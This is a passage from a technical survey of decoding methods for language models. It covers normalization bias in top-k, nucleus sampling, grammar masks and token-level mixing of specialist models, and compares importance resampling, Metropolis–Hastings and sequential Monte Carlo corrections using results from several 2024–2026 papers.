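They also compared the quality of the two versions of top-k and nucleus sampling on 15-token texts. At equal diversity, measured by entropy, the globally normalized versions produced text with a higher probability under the model. This is unsurprising, since they prove that global normalization maximizes the sum of entropy and average log-probability over the allowed texts. The result does not show that readers would prefer that text.

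Kempton and Burrell also discuss 2024 work by Gareev and colleagues, who concluded the opposite, that global normalization makes top-k and nucleus sampling worse. In those experiments, texts generated with and without global normalization differed in length by up to a factor of four. Global normalization tends to favor short texts, because each additional token is another chance for the filter to discard probability. A developer who switched to the sequence-level target without controlling length might therefore mainly notice shorter answers.

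### Grammar masks

Programs that need output in a fixed format, such as a date or a data file, often use a grammar mask. At each step, the mask blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible. Every completed output is therefore valid, but the distribution of outputs generally differs from what you would get by sampling without the mask and keeping only the valid outputs.

For a grammar mask, M(h) is the probability that the unmasked model would finish validly from h. The exact rule follows from Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model then finishes validly, and normalizes the results. The mask replaces that chance with 1 if any valid ending exists, however improbable, and with 0 otherwise.

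Suppose a form accepts either a date such as 2026-05-20 or the word "unknown". The model begins with "20" with probability 0.6 and with "unknown" with probability 0.4. After "20", the model continues in the accepted format only 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it writes "20 May 2026", which the form rejects. The mask allows "20" because a valid ending exists, so 60 percent of masked responses are dates. Without the mask, only 0.03/0.43, or 7 percent, of the model's valid responses are dates. The KL divergence from the masked distribution to the exact one is 0.95 nats.

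The user would probably prefer the mask's output here. The model could give the date but usually wrote it differently, and exact conditioning shifts probability toward "unknown" only because of that formatting preference. With a different grammar, a distortion of the same size could be harmful, because the mask could lead the model into an opening that it can only complete with nonsense.

The total variation distance between the masked and exact distributions is again at most 1 − Z(x), where Z(x) is now the share of unmasked responses that are valid. If a model follows the format 98 percent of the time without a mask, the mask can move at most 2 percentage points of probability away from the exact distribution. The bound is rarely this tight for long texts sampled with truncation, because an unfiltered model almost never keeps to the allowed tokens for 100 steps in a row.

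### From one model to several specialists

Raising a model's probabilities to the fourth power or applying a hard filter changes the model much more than mixing it with a closely related one does. Suppose the next token has two options, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Under a fourth power, the local normalizer ρ is 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.155. For two equally weighted specialists, one with these probabilities and the other with 0.5 for each option, ρ is √(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.995. Only variation in ρ causes error, so normalizers that stay this close to 1 can cause little error unless the response is long.

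The error also shrinks at a different rate. For α slightly above 1, log z(h) is about −(α − 1) · S(h), where S(h) is the ordinary Shannon entropy of the next token. Adding this up along the response and taking half the variance gives

KL(q ‖ p) ≈ ((α − 1)²/2) · Var[ Σₜ S(hₜ) ]

Kempton and Burrell's measurements roughly fit this. When the temperature drops from 0.98 to 0.95, α − 1 grows by a factor of 2.6 and the median difference in log ρ grows by a factor of 2.4.

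In Yang and colleagues' expansion, the intended change from sharpening is also proportional to (α − 1)². A milder temperature therefore reduces the error and the intended change together, and their ratio stays about the same. But as specialists move closer together, the error shrinks as δ⁴ while their divergence shrinks as δ², so the error becomes negligible relative to the divergence.

Even the direction of the bias can differ between sharpening one model with a power and mixing specialists. If an opening has thousands of plausible endings, sharpening one model makes the opening's continuation mass tiny, but mixing specialists that agree about those endings leaves it at 1. If each specialist is nearly certain of a different ending, sharpening either one alone gives a continuation mass near 1, but mixing them gives one close to 0.

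The single-model results are more relevant to specialists when the weights are outside the usual range. With λ well above 1, DeRa multiplies a large power of the aligned model by a negative power of the reference model. If the reference model were uniform over tokens and all responses had the same length, this product would be exactly the power distribution.

Temperature can also change the weights in an ordinary mixture. Dividing averaged logits by 0.7 turns two weights of 0.5 into weights of about 0.71, which sum to 1.43. The decoder then deviates from the sequence-level mixture raised to the same power, even where the specialists are identical. A large gap measured at temperature 0.7 may therefore come from temperature rather than from disagreement between the specialists.

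## Measurements on aligned models producing full responses

A developer who averages the logits of trained specialists usually hopes that the result will behave like a model trained on the combined reward. The obvious test is to train such a model and compare. Write π_c for this retrained model, q for the token-level product, p for the sequence-level mixture and π* for the exact optimum under the combined reward. Then every response satisfies

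log(q/π_c) = log(q/p) + log(p/π*) + log(π*/π_c)

The first term is the error from normalizing at every token. The second arises because the specialists are not exact optima, and the third because the retrained model is not an exact optimum. The terms can have opposite signs and cancel, so a close match between q and π_c doesn't show that any of them is small. Only the first can be estimated from the decoder's records, since it equals log Z(x) − log ρ.

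Comparing average rewards, like comparing win rates, is a weaker test still.

### Retraining experiments from 2024

The DeRa and MOD papers compared their decoders with retrained models. The DeRa paper, by Liu and colleagues, began with a toy task in which T5-small, a small text-to-text model, learned to write news summaries with a length between 40 and 50. The reward was 0 inside that range and −1 outside it. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards across values of λ, and their summaries had similar length distributions. This result is encouraging, but the test is undemanding because a decoder can get the lengths right while choosing quite different words.

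In the earlier summarization task, which used T5-Large on Reddit posts with λ from 0.5 to 10, DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates. An appendix reports a finer measure, based on pairs of summaries ranked by people: how often a model assigns the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, the two were close at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew.

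Liu and colleagues expected the approximation to fail for λ above 1, but their data can't show which part of it failed. Normalization bias and the training error that a large λ magnifies are both possible causes, and the models retrained at very low penalties may also be far from their optimum.

They also used DeRa for its intended purpose, choosing a penalty. Its scores on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions graded by GPT-4, suggested that the chat model Zephyr-7b would do nearly as well with twice its original penalty. A model retrained at that penalty scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. Evidently, a decoder can be good enough for choosing a hyperparameter even if it doesn't sample accurately.

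To test MOD, Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B specialists with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and for comparison retrained the same model on weighted sums of the rewards. On Reddit summaries, with one specialist for summary quality and one for faithfulness, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than retraining. On assistant dialogues, MOD did worse than retraining when the objectives were harmlessness and humor. In a third task, with specialists trained on preference data for quality and safety, a retraining method called MODPO did slightly better than MOD.

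No decoder can beat the exact optimum on the full objective, which includes the KL penalty. MOD's lead on summaries therefore means either that the retrained models fell short of their own optimum or that MOD moved further from the reference model, which increases the KL penalty but does not appear in plots of reward. The experiments also used greedy decoding, so they could not have detected a bias in sampling.

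### A larger comparison with retraining

Hamidieh and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in 2026 with many more combined rewards. They also trained a second time on the same combined reward with a different random seed, which shows how much the outcome varies by chance. In addition, they measured the relative KL, KL(π_c ‖ q) / KL(π_c ‖ π_ref), which is 0 if the decoder reproduces the retrained model exactly and above 1 if the reference model is closer to the retrained model than the decoder is.

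Most of the specialists are adapters, small sets of added weights, trained on top of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. One group of 20 was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each had a reward that a short program computes from the text, such as vocabulary diversity, formality or readability. A second group was trained on the same 20 rewards with DPO. Two further groups were trained using PPO with learned reward models, and one of these groups contains only a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist.

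Their recipe adds a composition strength γ, which multiplies the averaged log-ratios between the specialists and the reference model. GRPO rescales rewards within each prompt, so a model trained on an average of eight rewards moves about as far from the reference model as a model trained on one. Averaging the log-ratios of eight specialists produces a smaller shift. If the log-ratios have equal size and are uncorrelated, their average is only 1/√8, or about 35 percent, as large as one of them. Hamidieh and colleagues use only the specialists, not the retrained model, to calculate the γ that corrects for this shrinkage. In the earlier notation, each specialist then has weight γwᵢ and the reference model has weight 1 − γ, which is negative when γ exceeds 1.

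The table gives medians over the combined rewards. Reward error is how far the decoder's reward gain, as a fraction of the retrained model's gain, is from 1. The first two rows use the rescaled γ, and the last two use γ = 1.

| Specialists | Combined rewards | Reward error, decoder | Reward error, second training run | Relative KL | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, programmed rewards | 32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
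| DPO, programmed rewards | 32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four reward models | 8 | 0.08 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO, helpful and harmless | 3 | 0.22 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The DPO row shows that a decoder's rewards can be a poor guide to how close it is to the retrained model. The reward error is almost the same as in the GRPO row, but on most of the combined rewards the decoder was further from the retrained model than the reference model was. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the reason may be offline training, which learns from a fixed set of responses.

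On the GRPO specialists, the decoder at γ = 1 recovered noticeably less of the reward gain when more than two rewards were combined. For four or more rewards, the rescaling closed most of that gap. The sequence-level mixture at γ = 1 would have the same problem because its derivation assumes that training preserves the scale of the rewards, so the error does not depend on where the decoder normalizes.

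These results mostly come from greedy decoding. In two other experiments, the decoder sampled at temperature 1 and could write up to 2,048 tokens. In the first, it combined a specialist for correct answers with one for short answers on competition mathematics problems. For all three weightings, its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The better single specialist could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. For two of the weightings, the decoder was closer in relative KL to the retrained model than a second training run was, so its total error, including any normalization bias, was no larger than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

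The second experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a reward equal to tool-call correctness plus w times brevity of reasoning, with w up to 4. The reward weights sum to 1 + w, so the reference model has weight −w. At the two largest values of w, the decoder overshot, with shorter reasoning than the retrained model and a relative KL that rose with w. As with DeRa at large λ, the comparison cannot show whether normalization or magnified training error is responsible.

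The decoder also came close to a retrained model whose reward was not a weighted sum. Hamidieh and colleagues predicted the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from five specialists trained on smaller reward models of the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to the retrained model than a second training run was. This test covered only one target reward, and the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data.

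### Isolating the normalization error

None of these comparisons separates the three terms in the equation at the start of this section. Two 2026 papers use recorded local normalizers to estimate the first term on full responses.

Kurennoy and colleagues obtained lower bounds on KL(q ‖ p). For each batch of sampled responses, they subtracted the average of log ρ from the logarithm of the average ρ. The expected difference never exceeds KL(q ‖ p) and approaches it as the batch grows. They trained pairs of DPO adapters on Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small open-weight model, and sampled eight batches of 17 responses for each of 1,319 prompts in two tasks. The table gives their 95 percent lower bounds on the average divergence, in nats. Weights are on accuracy in the first row and on helpfulness in the second.

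| Specialists and task | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and brevity, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.742 | 1.644 | 1.330 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, conversations (HH-RLHF) | 0.063 | 0.280 | 0.158 |

If the divergence is d nats, a response sampled from the token-level product is, on geometric average, e^d times as probable under that decoder as under the mixture. This ratio is about 5 for 1.644 nats and about 1.3 for 0.280 nats. The bounds are highest at equal weights, which is consistent with the factor w(1 − w) in the small-disagreement formula.

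The same mathematics specialists show little divergence over a short stretch of text. Kurennoy and colleagues started halfway through reference answers to 50 questions and enumerated all continuations of up to four tokens, using only the reference model's eight most probable tokens at each step. With equal weights, the average divergence was 0.00131 nats. If the error grew in proportion to length, it would reach 1.644 nats after about 5,000 tokens, far more than a grade-school problem needs. If it grew with the square of the length, it would reach that level after about 140 tokens.

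The two measurements differ in more than length, because the enumeration removed improbable tokens and started from typical prefixes. Still, the contrast suggests that disagreements accumulate unevenly across full answers. Answer length is a likely reason, since long answers tend to have lower ρ and the specialists were trained to differ about length. Consistent with this, correcting the decoder shortened its answers.

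Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the divergence itself for three combined rewards on the GRPO specialists, each at γ = 1 and at the rescaled γ. For each of the six settings, they sampled 64 responses per prompt to 16 prompts, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 96 tokens per response. They used ρ as an importance weight to approximate the mixture.

| Rewards combined | γ | KL(q ‖ p), nats per response | Effective sample size | Change in reward after reweighting | Relative KL, token-level product | Relative KL, mixture |
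|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 53% | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 48% | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 20% | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 21% | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 11% | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The divergence increases with the number of rewards and with γ. At 2.72 nats, the geometric-average factor is about 15.

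The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted samples are worth. It is usually calculated as (Σρ)²/Σρ², summed over the sampled responses. It is 64 if all 64 weights are equal and close to 1 if one response has nearly all the weight. The table gives it as a fraction of the samples, so 53 percent corresponds to about 34 responses per prompt and 11 percent to about 7.

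With so few effective samples, the estimates in the last row are unreliable. An estimate of KL(q ‖ p) from a finite batch tends to be too low, for the same reason that the bounds of Kurennoy and colleagues are lower bounds. A standard approximation puts the shortfall at about 0.01 nats in the first row and 0.06 in the last, but it assumes that the 64 samples include the responses with the largest weights. If the mixture favors a kind of response that the decoder almost never produces, that kind would be missing from the batch, and neither the estimated divergence nor the effective sample size would reveal it.

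### A different distribution with the same reward

Reweighting changed the combined reward by at most 0.03, in units of one standard deviation of a single reward across a large pool of responses. The change in any average score equals the covariance between that score and the normalized weight ρ/Z(x). With an effective sample size of 11 percent, reweighting can shift an average by up to 2.8 of the score's standard deviations. The mixture and the token-level product therefore differ considerably here, but in ways that are almost unrelated to the combined reward.

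The measured changes are about as large as sampling noise would produce. The equally weighted average of eight uncorrelated rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.35. With 1,024 responses and an effective sample size of 11 percent, the noise in the reward change is therefore roughly 0.03. In the first row, it is roughly 0.02. The experiment therefore can't show whether the mixture's reward is slightly higher or lower, but its results make a difference of 0.1 unlikely in these settings.

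The reweighting test also provides little evidence about general quality, because the rewards measure only features of the text. An answer can become better or worse without any change in its readability score or share of adverbs. For the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists, Hamidieh and colleagues compared the decoder with retraining but did not report this test.

The 96-token cap also limits the variation in response length. The prompts come from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and many answers would run past the cap. Cutting them off removes most of the variation in length, which is one of the main reasons ρ varies. The divergence in the table is 0.006 to 0.028 nats per token. At the same rate, it would reach 3 to 14 nats over 500 tokens, but the measurements don't show whether it continues to accumulate at that rate.

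### Why the mixture was further from the retrained model

The last two columns of the table show the most surprising result. The sequence-level mixture removes the normalization error, yet it was further from the retrained model than the token-level product was in all six settings. The difference was statistically significant in five of them.

The local-normalizer identity shows what this means. Substituting p = q · ρ/Z(x) into the two divergences gives

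KL(π_c ‖ p) − KL(π_c ‖ q) = E_c[ −log ρ ] − ( −log Z(x) )

where E_c averages over responses from the retrained model. At γ = 1, −log ρ is the total disagreement among the specialists along a response. The mixture is further away exactly when the retrained model's responses have an average disagreement above −log Z(x). Responses sampled from the token-level product always have an average above that threshold, by KL(q ‖ p), and responses sampled from the mixture always have one below it, by KL(p ‖ q). So the retrained model did not avoid text on which the specialists disagree as strongly as the mixture does. (When γ is above 1, the equation still holds, but −log ρ is no longer purely a measure of disagreement.)

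This could not happen if the specialists and the retrained model were all exact optima, because the mixture would then be the same as the retrained model. Training error must therefore contribute, and a variation on the four-response example shows how it can cancel the decoder's error.

Suppose that the reference model gives each of the four responses probability 1/4 and that β = 1. This time both rewards give ln 3 to responses that begin with 0 and ln 5 to responses that begin with 1, whatever the ending. The exact optimum for either reward, or for any mixture of the two, begins with 1 with probability 5/8 and chooses + or − with equal probability. Now suppose that training gets the first token's probabilities right but leaves each specialist with an accidental preference after a 1, so that one gives + probability 0.9 and the other gives − probability 0.9.

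These specialists have the same probabilities as those in the original example. The token-level product again begins with 1 with probability 5/8, and averaging at the second token cancels the accidental preferences, so the product is exactly optimal. The mixture applies the same penalty to the accidental preferences as it would to a real conflict. This multiplies the weight of 1 as the first token by 0.6, so the mixture begins with 1 only half the time. Its divergence from the optimum is 0.032 nats, the same as the token-level product's divergence when the conflict was real.

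The continuation mass is low whether the specialists disagree because their rewards conflict or because of chance in training, so a developer who has only the specialists' probabilities can't tell which is the cause. The mixture should avoid the branch if the rewards conflict, but if the disagreement is due to chance, training on the combined reward would not steer a model away from it.

Some of the differences between these specialists are plausibly accidental, since they trained for only 28 steps on about 1,500 prompts. There is also direct evidence that they are not exact optima. For an exact optimum, log(πᵢ/π_ref) equals rᵢ/β plus a constant for each prompt, so the log-ratios of 20 exact specialists would vary along as many directions as their 20 rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the log-ratios of the GRPO specialists varied along only about half as many effective directions,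 a count that gives little weight to directions with little variance. No experiment in the paper measures how much of the specialists' disagreement is due to chance rather than to their rewards.

The retrained model was trained with the same short recipe as the specialists, so it may fall on the token-level product's side of the threshold because of its own errors. In that case, the mixture could still be closer to the true optimum π*. The result describes the model that training produced, and Hamidieh and colleagues draw the suitably narrow conclusion that normalization is not what limits their method on this set of specialists.

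Noisy weights are unlikely to explain the result. If log Z(x) is estimated from the 64 sampled responses, the estimate is too low on average. By the equation above, this makes the mixture look closer to the retrained model than it is, which biases the comparison against the finding. The small number of settings is a more serious limitation. The test covers three of the 32 combined rewards, and all six settings share one reference model and one set of specialists. A significant difference across 16 prompts is weak evidence that larger models or specialists trained for longer would show the same order.

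### Whether the mixture is the right target

There is still a good argument for the mixture when the specialists are imperfect, because it remains optimal for their implicit rewards and is the best compromise between them in KL divergence. A developer has reason to want it if they value how the specialists behave as well as the rewards behind them. If two carefully tested assistants disagree sharply about how to continue after some opening, it may be sensible to avoid that opening even if nobody knows why they disagree.

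For a developer who wants the optimum under the original rewards, everything depends on how accurate the specialists are. Hamidieh and colleagues prove a bound on the mixture's distance from that optimum. Let e be the largest error, over all responses to a prompt, in the logarithm of the weighted product, ignoring any error that is the same for every response. Then

KL(p ‖ π*) ≤ e²/2

With an error of 1 nat on complete responses, the divergence is thus at most 0.5 nats, and with an error of 2 nats it is at most 2 nats. Errors of 0.02 nats per token with the same sign add up to about 2 nats over 96 tokens, and the bound is then at least as large as most of the normalization errors in the table. For small errors, the divergence is about half the variance of the error over responses sampled from the mixture, so typical errors cause less divergence than the bound allows. Hamidieh and colleagues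 warn that this approximation fails if the mixture sometimes produces a rare response with a very large error, such as one that exploits a flaw in the reward.

The bound covers only the mixture, which makes the mixture easier to analyze than the token-level product but not necessarily more accurate. When e is small, the mixture is close to the optimum, and removing the normalization error is worthwhile if that error is larger. When e is large, the two errors can add up or cancel, and they seem to have partly cancelled in the six settings measured so far.

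A sampler could also apply a partial correction by weighting responses by ρ^c, where c = 0 gives the token-level product and c = 1 gives the mixture. Differentiating the divergence from the retrained model at c = 0 shows that a slight correction brings the sampler closer to that model whenever the retrained model's responses have less average disagreement than the token-level product's. The published comparison covers only c = 0 and c = 1, so a partial correction could still do better than both. That would be the natural outcome if some of the specialists' disagreement reflects their rewards and the rest is noise.

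## Correcting the bias and what the correction buys

Correcting the token-level product also tests whether its normalization error affects answer quality. The correction moves the output toward the sequence-level mixture without changing the specialists or their weights, so any change in quality comes from reducing that error.

### Choosing among complete responses

The simplest methods generate M complete responses with the token-level product and return one of them. The decoder sums log z(h) while generating each response, which gives the importance weight ρ at the end, so scoring a candidate requires no reward model or second pass.

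Importance resampling, in full sampling-importance-resampling, picks one of the M candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their values of ρ.

Independence Metropolis–Hastings goes through the candidates in order. It starts with the first as the current response y. Each later candidate y′ replaces the current response with probability

min( 1, ρ(y′)/ρ(y) )

After testing the last candidate, the algorithm returns the current response. The unknown normalizer Z(x) cancels in the acceptance ratio. The candidates don't depend on one another, so a server can generate them all in one batch. Karan and Du's sampler for power distributions also used Metropolis–Hastings, but it rewrote parts of a draft and had to finish each rewrite before starting the next.

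In the four-response example, ρ is 1 for responses that begin with 0 and 0.6 for those that begin with 1. The probability that a response begins with 1 is 5/8 under the token-level product and 1/2 under the mixture. With two candidates, Metropolis–Hastings can return a response that begins with 1 in two ways. The probability that both candidates begin with 1 is (5/8)² = 25/64. The probability that the first begins with 0, the second begins with 1, and the algorithm accepts the second is 3/8 × 5/8 × 0.6 = 9/64. If the first begins with 1 and the second with 0, the algorithm always accepts the second, so the total is 34/64, or 17/32.

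One update thus reduces the excess over 1/2 in the probability that the output begins with 1 from 1/8 to 1/32. Each further candidate divides the excess by four, so three candidates leave 1/128. Importance resampling reduces the bias more slowly here. Its output begins with 1 with probability 0.566 after two candidates and 0.545 after three. In KL divergence from the mixture, two candidates reduce the error from 0.032 nats to 0.002 with Metropolis–Hastings and to 0.009 with resampling.

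Some natural shortcuts break the correction. Kurennoy and colleagues warn that clipping the weights or dividing log ρ by response length generally changes the target. A top-k or nucleus filter on the averaged distribution removes responses that the mixture can produce, so the decoder has to apply any mask to each specialist separately, before computing z(h). The target is then the mixture of the masked specialists. Always returning the candidate with the largest ρ is also wrong, because it favors agreement far more than the mixture does.

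### What the theory guarantees

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for every M, the output distribution of Metropolis–Hastings is at least as close to the mixture as importance resampling's. This holds for KL divergence in both directions, total variation distance and a wider family of divergences. Under both KL divergences and total variation distance, Metropolis–Hastings is strictly closer whenever M is at least 2 and the token-level product is not already exact.

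The proof puts Metropolis–Hastings and importance resampling in the same form. Give each candidate an independent random number U between 0 and 1. Returning the candidate with the largest ρ/U has the same output distribution as Metropolis–Hastings. Returning the candidate with the largest ρ/E, where E = −log(1 − U), is importance resampling. The ratio E/U increases with U, so whenever the two rules choose different candidates, Metropolis–Hastings chooses the one with the larger ρ. Both methods return high-ρ responses less often than the mixture does, so choosing them more often reduces the error. No other rule that uses only the recorded weights can improve on Metropolis–Hastings in one problem without doing worse in another.

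The advantage is largest when the specialists are close together. Recall that δ measures their separation and that the uncorrected error shrinks as δ⁴. For a fixed set of possible responses,

KL after Metropolis–Hastings ≈ C_M · δ^(4M)

KL after importance resampling ≈ (C₁/M²) · δ⁴

where the constants C_M depend on the specialists but not on δ. With three candidates, halving the separation divides the first error by about 4,096 and the second by about 16.

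The recorded weights also give a lower bound on the improvement. The mixture p maximizes the consensus objective, −Σᵢ wᵢ KL(μ ‖ πᵢ), which equals log Z(x) − KL(μ ‖ p) for any distribution μ over responses, so reducing KL(μ ‖ p) by d nats raises the objective by d. The earlier lower bound on the normalization error was the expected value of log(average of ρ) − (average of log ρ) over a pool of M candidates. The same value is a lower bound on the gain from either correction method. If the specialists are exact optima, β times this value is also a lower bound on the gain in the KL-regularized reward. In the four-response example with M = 2, the bound is 0.015 nats, and the actual gains are 0.030 for Metropolis–Hastings and 0.023 for resampling.

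No similar calculation can certify that the remaining error is small, because the pool may lack a kind of response that the mixture favors. Kurennoy and colleagues give an example with Z(x) = 0.01, a correction that uses 17 candidates and a test that uses 50 recorded responses. If the test's upper bound on the remaining total variation distance is valid 95 percent of the time, the bound must be at least 0.33 in 45 percent of runs, even when the true distance is zero.

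### Long responses

A selection rule can only return one of the candidates it is given. This limits every rule on long responses, even one that uses the exact mixture. The number of candidates needed for a given accuracy is roughly exp(KL(p ‖ q)), which can grow exponentially with length because KL(p ‖ q) can grow in proportion to length.

For N independent blocks, each a copy of the four-response example, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.0323N nats. The required number of candidates is about 25 for 100 blocks and about 10¹⁴ for 1,000 blocks, and the theorem implies that even 10¹⁴ candidates would leave a total variation distance of about one half. An algorithm that looks one token ahead can sample exactly with computation that grows linearly in N. It computes the local normalizer after each possible first token of a block and multiplies that token's weight by it. The exponential growth therefore comes from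 waiting for complete responses, though looking one token ahead is enough only because each conflict in this example comes right after the choice that leads to it.

### Correcting while the text is still growing

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects partial responses. It keeps M of them, called particles, and repeats the following steps:

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token from the token-level product.
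2. Multiply the particle's weight by the local normalizer z(h) at the prefix it has just extended.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw M new particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal.

Resampling copies particles on which the specialists have agreed and tends to drop those on which they have disagreed. The final weighted particles approximate the mixture, and the approximation becomes exact as the number of particles, M, goes to infinity. The effective sample size is the usual measure of how uneven the weights are.

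The token-level product is the natural proposal for sampling tokens because, as Chan and colleagues prove, it minimizes the variance of the weight update at a given prefix. That variance is zero, since the weight is multiplied by the same factor z(h) whichever token is sampled. The updates differ only between particles with different prefixes.

Resampling early saves computation on openings that have already led to conflict, which should help with long responses. But a particle's weight at that point contains no information about later disagreement, and every round of resampling adds noise and reduces the variety of particles.

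### Tests where the exact answer is known

Kurennoy and colleagues compared these methods on problems small enough to enumerate. Three artificial specialists with random next-token probabilities shared a vocabulary of four tokens and generated responses of 3 to 10 tokens. Averaged over random specialists, the first Metropolis–Hastings update removed 70 to 95 percent of the KL divergence, depending on the setting. The reduction was smallest when the specialists' distributions were sharply peaked, where the mean divergence fell from 0.603 nats to 0.181 with two candidates and 0.009 with nine.

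The table gives estimated total variation distances from the mixture for one problem of each kind. Each correction could use as much model computation as nine complete responses.

| Method | 6 tokens | 6 tokens, peaked | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level product | 0.238 | 0.516 | 0.302 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Importance resampling | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, resampling when needed | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
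| Sequential Monte Carlo, resampling at every step | 0.052 | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| Candidate with the largest ρ | 0.472 | 0.215 | 0.412 |

In two of the three problems, picking the largest ρ is worse than no correction. Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest estimated error in 17 of 23 such problems, and sequential Monte Carlo clearly beat it in one. This ranking may not hold for long answers, because ten tokens are too few for the main advantage of early resampling to appear.

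The same paper tested trained specialists on the four-token continuations of mathematics answers described earlier. Halfway through an answer, with equal weights and two candidates, Metropolis–Hastings removed 96.8 percent of the average divergence and resampling removed 76.0 percent. Both reductions were tiny in absolute terms because the divergence was only 0.0013 nats before correction.

From the start of the answer, using nine candidates reduced the average from 0.00123 nats to 0.00011 with Metropolis–Hastings and 0.00020 with resampling. One of the 50 questions accounted for about 98 percent of the difference between the methods. For a typical question, the theorem's guarantee makes no visible difference over four tokens.

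### Full answers to mathematics problems

For complete responses, Kurennoy and colleagues reused the specialist pairs and pools of 17 candidates from which they had estimated the normalization error. For the accuracy and brevity specialists on GSM8K, the lower bounds on that error are also lower bounds on the gain in the consensus objective from using 17 candidates, so the gain exceeds one nat at two of the three weights.

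The table shows accuracy in percent, with mean length in tokens in parentheses.

| Accuracy weight | Token-level product | Metropolis–Hastings, M = 3 | Metropolis–Hastings, M = 17 | Majority vote, M = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.5 (260) | 89.3 (248) | 89.7 (244) | 91.2 (256) |
| 0.5 | 88.9 (292) | 90.1 (272) | 90.2 (264) | 91.3 (287) |
| 0.75 | 89.2 (330) | 90.2 (304) | 90.3 (288) | 91.5 (324) |

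The correction makes answers shorter and more accurate, and most of the accuracy gain comes with the first two extra candidates. A developer could not get the same result by adjusting the weights. With 17 candidates and a weight of 0.75, the corrected decoder is 90.3 percent accurate at 288 tokens. The uncorrected decoder uses about as many tokens at a weight of 0.5 but is 88.9 percent accurate.

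This is the clearest evidence from aligned specialists that the normalization error affects quality, though the effect is about one percentage point. It does not prove that closeness to the mixture improves quality. The correction favors responses on which the two specialists agree, and long, confused solutions plausibly produce both more disagreement and more mistakes. Choosing candidates by length alone would be a useful control.

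Majority voting on the same pools was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than Metropolis–Hastings at M = 17, although its answers were 12 to 36 tokens longer. With two candidates, voting did slightly worse because it can only break a disagreement by taking the earlier answer. If a developer cares only about accuracy and software can compare the task's answers, voting is a better use of the extra candidates. Resampling and Metropolis–Hastings differed by at most 0.14 points in accuracy, so the choice between them hardly matters for this task.

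### Helpfulness against harmlessness

On HH-RLHF conversations, the guaranteed gains in the consensus objective are smaller, below 0.3 nats at every weight. Two GPT-2-large reward models scored the responses. The table gives mean scores before and after correction with 17 candidates.

| Helpfulness weight | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.611 → 1.534 | −0.832 → −0.790 | −0.221 → −0.209 |
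| 0.5 | 1.802 → 1.690 | −1.043 → −0.953 | 0.379 → 0.368 |
| 0.75 | 1.989 → 1.875 | −1.231 → −1.164 | 1.184 → 1.115 |

The correction made responses less helpful and more harmless at every weight. The weighted score, which reflects the balance the user asked for, fell at weights of 0.5 and 0.75. Its change at 0.25 was within the noise.

Lowering the helpfulness weight has much the same effect as the correction. Interpolating between the uncorrected results at weights of 0.5 and 0.25 gives a harmlessness score of about −0.92 at a helpfulness score of 1.690, compared with −0.95 for the corrected decoder at the same helpfulness. By these scores, using 17 candidates gains the developer nothing over using one candidate with a different weight.

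A lower weighted score does not contradict the theory. The mixture is optimal for the reward minus a KL penalty, so a correction can lower the reward and still improve the full objective by keeping the output closer to the reference model. The specialists are also imperfect. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case in which the specialists' errors make each additional candidate move the output further from the true optimum while raising the consensus objective. *PoEM*'s reweighting test left the combined reward almost unchanged, which is consistent with this account.

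### The price of extra candidates

In Kurennoy and colleagues' timing tests, one H200 processor served one prompt at a time. On GSM8K, generating three candidates increased the average waiting time by 16 to 20 percent compared with generating a single response, and generating nine increased it by 29 to 35 percent. On HH-RLHF, the increases were about 11 percent for three candidates and 17 to 20 percent for nine.

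The waiting time rises so little because a processor that handles one response at a time has spare capacity. The number of generated tokens still grows in proportion to M. On a busy server, other users' requests would fill that capacity, so three candidates may take up closer to three times as much server time as one.

Correcting a single sharpened model can help much more. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution with α = 4. It samples each particle's tokens at low temperature and weights the particles to correct for the local normalizers this introduces. To keep the weights from becoming too uneven early, the method raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first part of the response.

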